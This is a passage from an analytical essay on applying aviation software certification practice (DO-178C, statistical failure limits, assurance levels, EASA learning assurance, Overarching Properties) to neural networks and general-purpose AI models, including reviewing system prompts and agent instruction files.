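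Rushby's formula also shows how far Levy and Perl's proposal is from aviation practice. An image classifier known to make mistakes has no chance of being perfect, so the first factor is 1 and the case depends entirely on measuring how often the classifier fails. This is the nuclear approach, but with a limit a million times stricter than nuclear testing usually aims for.

### The number of samples

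RoMA estimates a failure probability per altered image, but Levy and Perl compare the result with a limit per hour. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If each image had a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a dangerous failure, the rate would be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 36,000 times the limit. The true relation is more complicated, because one misread image may do no harm and consecutive images are similar. Certification would require an explanation of how errors on single images add up to a failure to brake.

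Lohn made a similar calculation in 2020. A classifier processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 per cent accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the rate he roughly matches with Level D. The best classifiers of the time ranked the wrong label first for more than one image in ten in a standard test. That error rate is out of date, but the conversion from images to hours still applies.

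Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples it needs to certify a 10⁻⁹ failure limit at 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the number. For independent samples with values between 0 and 1, it is ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²). A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take around 73,000 years at a million a second.

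A test with no failures needs far fewer samples. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* samples would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which falls to 1 per cent at about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples. A fast enough computer could process that many images in a little over an hour. Finding the images is the difficulty, because they have to be independent examples of what the system will meet on the road, so billions of altered copies of a few photographs would not qualify.

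RoMA needs so few samples because it extends the normal curve to failures it has never observed. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the threshold has to be about six standard deviations above the average score. A run of 1,000 samples will rarely include a score even four standard deviations above the average, so the data can't show whether the curve still fits at six.

Suppose one altered image in a million falls into a small pocket where the network fails badly. A test with 1,000 samples would miss the pocket 99.9 per cent of the time, and the sampled images' scores could look normal. The real failure rate would be at least 1,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a pocket could lead to an unsafe system being certified. Daniels similarly warns that software reliability models often assume a normal distribution, although defects tend to cluster.

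The proposal looks much more practical with a looser limit. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per image takes about 46,000 independent samples without a failure. Designers could then add other protection, as they do in aircraft. Lohn notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts, and Rushby suggests a simple, separately assured monitor that checks for violations of the safety requirements. A second sensor or a monitor helps only if it doesn't fail on the same inputs as the network.

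### Unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks

A certificate covers only the range of inputs that the authority chose. If that range excludes heavy snow, the certified failure rate doesn't apply to driving in it. Levy and Perl want a monitor to detect conditions outside the range and trigger a safe fallback, such as a controlled stop. Lohn points out that some systems have no safe way to stop making decisions. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so its makers also need to know how well it performs on unfamiliar inputs.

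The proposal doesn't cover fairness or how to explain a model's decisions. Levy and Perl also leave how to govern general-purpose models as an open problem, and without a defined use it is hard to say which inputs an authority should include.

The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl follow aviation in leaving them out, since the FAA's safety analysis excludes sabotage from the external events it considers, and the industry has separate security standards such as DO-326. But the exclusion matters more for an AI system that strangers can query as often as they like. RoMA assumes that harmful changes to an input occur at random, but an attacker could search for a one-in-a-million failure and, after finding it, trigger it every time.

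## Whether requirements and assurance levels can apply to general-purpose models

A statistical certificate needs a stated range of inputs. DO-178C also needs written requirements, a function with a known worst failure, and conditions to test it in. General-purpose models fit all these needs poorly because their behaviour comes from training rather than a written design, they have no single function, and nobody can list everything people will use them for.

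### Where the standard stops fitting

Programmers write ordinary code to satisfy a requirement, so they can document the link between the two. A neural network's output depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the output fits the training data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concedes that the usual links between requirements and implementation "are broken" for learned systems.

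Developers can still measure a neural network's code coverage, but the result means little. The code mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so it runs nearly the same instructions whatever the input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input exercised 100 per cent of the code. They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C lets developers verify separately. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which they consider impossible for a large model.

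They did find a way to comply at Level D. The developer trains the network before software development begins and hands it to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links don't matter. Developers can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance at any level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since shown compatibility up to Level C for a few uses, such as classifying runway signs. So the standard doesn't exclude machine learning altogether, but the Level D route doesn't help with a system whose failure could kill people.

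Choosing an assurance level is a separate problem. Safety analysts derive it from the worst failure of a function, but the same general-purpose model might suggest names for a cat, where an error has no safety effect, and summarise a patient's allergies, where an error could be fatal. If a regulator set the level by the worst conceivable use, every such model would be Level A, and no developer could currently meet the objectives. If the regulator set it by typical use, the level would be too low for uses like the allergy summary.

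Testing also depends on use. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf complains that most AI assessments audit a system's general properties without saying where it will operate, and thinks general-purpose models have so many applications that evaluating their risks has become intractable. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular rules, and they have no standard way to certify "generic" vehicles for every domain.

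Aviation's record suggests that the loss of code traceability is not the most serious of these problems. Rushby concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The finding is rough, based on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, because companies don't publish their internal data. It may also partly reflect the success of DO-178B, which Rushby thinks is effective at removing coding errors. He suspected that the weak point was the step from system requirements to software requirements. If he is right, an AI developer who found a perfect substitute for code traceability would still be exposed to requirements errors, the kind that aviation handles worst.

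Khlaaf similarly criticises AI developers who equate safety with value alignment, the agreement of a system's goals and behaviour with human values. She classes alignment as a kind of system requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. Developers derive this safety requirement from a hazard analysis, which again requires knowing how the system will be used.

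### Certifying each use

Khlaaf proposes assessing a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. She borrows the term operational design domain (ODD) from self-driving cars, where it means the stated conditions and uses a system is designed for. Her version covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the organisation's assets.

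Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The application is health, the route is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer in a patient who is not white. The assessors rate the severity and likelihood, choose a remedy, and repeat the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable.

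This resembles aviation's practice of approving software only as part of a larger product. According to Rushby, the reason is that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, false signals about the thrust reversers caused wing slats to retract during take-off. A model in a hospital could likewise fail because of how it exchanges data with the patient records system, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this.

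The method gives assessors a defined function again, from which they can derive an assurance level and a range of conditions to test. It doesn't provide a way to estimate how likely a hazard is, which Khlaaf calls an open problem and leaves outside her paper. It also assumes that people will keep to the certified use. A pilot can't give a flight control computer tasks outside its function, but a chatbot's users can type any request, so the company deploying the chatbot would have to enforce the limits on its use.

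Certification by use is harder to apply to dangers that don't depend on the approved use, including the danger during development that Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate for summarising medical records doesn't cover what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. Khlaaf's method can cover some harms during development, including her example of distress among workers who label hateful material for training, but assessors can only record hazards they think of. Certification by use therefore seems right for deployed products, but regulators would still need separate controls on training and on access to the model itself, such as the permission to train that Salvador proposes.

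### Assurance levels for AI security

Cox (2024), in *AI-DAL*, tries to apply the assurance levels directly to AI, to help regulators decide how much security a system needs. Where aviation considers the effects of a failure on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, Cox considers the effects on the larger systems that depend on the AI, on the organisation that runs it, and on people and society.

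| Level | Worst effect of a failure in AI-DAL |
|---|---|
| A | Physical harm, including death, or mass disruption such as legal or financial collapse |
| B | Significant economic, social or emotional harm, or failure of a mission-critical system |
| C | Lesser economic, social or emotional harm, or failure of the organisation |
| D | Inconvenience to users, or costs to the organisation |
| E | No impact |

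The wider categories are useful for cases such as a company that verifies the identity of bank customers. An outage there might injure nobody but could stop many people from reaching their money. Cox also wants to cover organisations that are "too big to fail", whose collapse would do damage well beyond their own products. That could apply to a company whose model thousands of other businesses rely on.

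The scheme is based only on what would happen if the system failed completely, not on how likely that is. Aviation also derives its levels from severity, so leaving out likelihood is a smaller departure than it may seem. The focus on complete failure is a bigger weakness, especially for security. Customers would be annoyed if a bank's chatbot stopped working, but they could lose their savings if an attacker took control of it while it kept running. Aviation's analysts, by contrast, consider malfunction and uncommanded action as well as loss of function.

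AI-DAL also lacks a list of objectives for each level, which is what gives aviation's levels their force. Cox proposes a certification plan and traceable records of compliance, but leaves the security requirements for each level and the methods for producing the records to later work. Without those requirements, a developer told that its system is Level B doesn't know what to do differently. Since the level depends on what the system is used for, the scheme can assign a level to a bank's chatbot but not to the general-purpose model behind it, unless the regulator assumes the worst use.

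### Aviation's new rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators and engineers are working on substitutes for code traceability. One is learning assurance, which EASA set out in a concept paper on machine learning. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds stages for training and checking the model, which turns the V into a W. According to Christensen and colleagues, the developer must estimate how well performance will carry over to new inputs and show that the model behaves stably across the whole operational design domain, including unusual cases.

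*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of evidence with a camera system that detects other aircraft. The developer lists the conditions the system will meet, such as weather, time of day and types of aircraft, and how often each occurs, then collects images to match. The images for the final test must come from separate flights. The developer also records every version of the data, code and trained model, so a reviewer can trace a model back to the data used to develop it, but not a particular weight to a particular requirement.

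EASA began to turn its approach into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. The rules may cover much more than image classifiers, since Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes their scope under the heading "From Machine Learning to Generative AI". But EASA told a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization that AI assurance means evidence that a system performs its "intended function" within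 its "declared operational domain", which a developer can't provide if they can declare neither.

EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are also writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes it as a shift from complete requirements to a complete operational design domain, from tracing code to tracing data and models, and from deterministic behaviour to statistical limits on performance. In June 2026 he listed it as in development, with a target of December 2026. Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August.

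Christensen and colleagues' work shows how strong the evidence can be for a narrow function. They studied simplified collision-avoidance systems in which a large table gives the correct advice for every listed situation. In the horizontal version, the advice is one of five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table is too big for current aircraft computers, so they trained a small network to reproduce it and then checked every entry. In the best designs, the network got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. They stored the correct advice for the remaining entries in a second, much smaller table, which the system consults before it uses the network. The combination gives the correct advice for every entry, but the check does not cover situations that fall between entries.

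This works because the correct answers existed before training began. Nobody has a table of correct answers for a general-purpose model, and people would disagree about the correct answers to many requests.

Engineers mostly from GE have tried a different approach for a function without such a table. In Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, they build a safety argument on the three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards:

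- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system does what its definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

The FAA published the report but states that it is not FAA policy. The example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The engineers treat the system as Level A. They look for ways the network could contribute to an accident, then write requirements to prevent or contain each one. Some requirements apply to the training data and others to the surrounding equipment. For instance, the flight management system must raise an alarm if all three position estimates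 disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The engineers don't try to trace parts of the network to requirements, even though it is tiny by current standards, with 160 neurons in its four main layers.

That alarm depends on the networks making different mistakes. In tests on simulated images, the network's error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. Three similar networks could share that weakness and agree on a wrong position without triggering the alarm. Paul and colleagues present the redundancy only as a simple illustration. They also admit that it is hard to prove that engineers have found every failure condition, and they list how to measure failure probabilities as an open question.

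Intent directly addresses the bad requirements that worried Rushby, so the properties may be a better starting point for AI than DO-178C's own objectives. But innocuity would be very hard to show for a general-purpose model. If an airline used one only to summarise maintenance reports, almost all of the model's other abilities would be unnecessary, and the airline would have to show that none of them could cause unacceptable harm. The airline could filter out unusual inputs, as the runway system does, but the report also leaves open how to define "unusual" for complex inputs.

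The FAA recommends beginning with low-risk functions and using the existing assurance levels as a starting point. This is sensible for aircraft because the regulator can hold back a dangerous function until engineers have more experience. General-purpose models are already sold for a wide range of uses, so their regulators have no similar way to approve low-risk functions first.

### Checking the instructions instead of the model

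Zietsman accepts that aviation's requirements can't be applied to AI systems as a whole. He proposes applying them to the documents that instruct those systems, such as system prompts for models and AGENTS.md files for AI agents. These documents stay fixed until somebody edits them, so a reviewer can check them even if the model's output varies.

He wants each document to link its rules to ways of checking them, say what evidence would be good enough, and state when it expires. The last idea comes from DO-330, the companion to DO-178C on software tools. A company that relies on a tool to check its code may first have to qualify it, meaning show that it can be trusted for that job. When the company wants to use the tool again, there are three possibilities:

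1. If the tool and its surroundings are unchanged, the qualification still holds.
2. If only the surroundings have changed, the company must show that the new ones are equivalent.
3. If the tool has changed, the company must work out what the change affects and requalify those parts.

Applied to AI, this would mean that if a shop wrote instructions for a customer service agent and later let the agent issue refunds, it would have to show that the old instructions were still adequate. Zietsman calls the comparison structural, since a qualified tool and a set of instructions do different jobs. The comparison is still useful, because the shop would have to justify continuing to use the instructions instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

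In a companion study, he reports that 37 per cent of the 34 AI governance documents in his collection fell below his quality threshold. That isn't a whole number of documents, so the figure is presumably an average across several raters. When he added two more criteria and raised the threshold from 2.5 out of 5 to 3.5 out of 7, the share rose to 94 per cent, or 32 documents. Much of that rise follows from the scoring. One of the new criteria was whether a document says when it needs review, and every document scored zero on it, so each needed 3.5 points from the other six to pass.

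The zero is still informative, since it depends less on where Zietsman set the threshold. The percentages are weaker evidence. He designed the scoring system, the raters were AI models, and he acknowledges that using the system to score documents doesn't validate it. He also has no data on whether low-scoring documents lead to more failures.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model obeys the document. Zietsman agrees, and claims only that a document with stated expiry conditions gives people a clear occasion to review it. Rushby's finding offers some support for the idea, because it suggests that better requirements would prevent many failures. But the aviation software he had in mind generally met its requirements, so correcting a requirement could be expected to correct the behaviour. A language model may fail to follow a corrected instruction, or follow it only for some wordings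 of a request. DO-178C calls for tests of the finished program and doesn't accept good requirements as evidence that the program meets them. The shop would likewise have to test its agent with the instructions in place, on the kinds of requests customers make, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its permissions changed.
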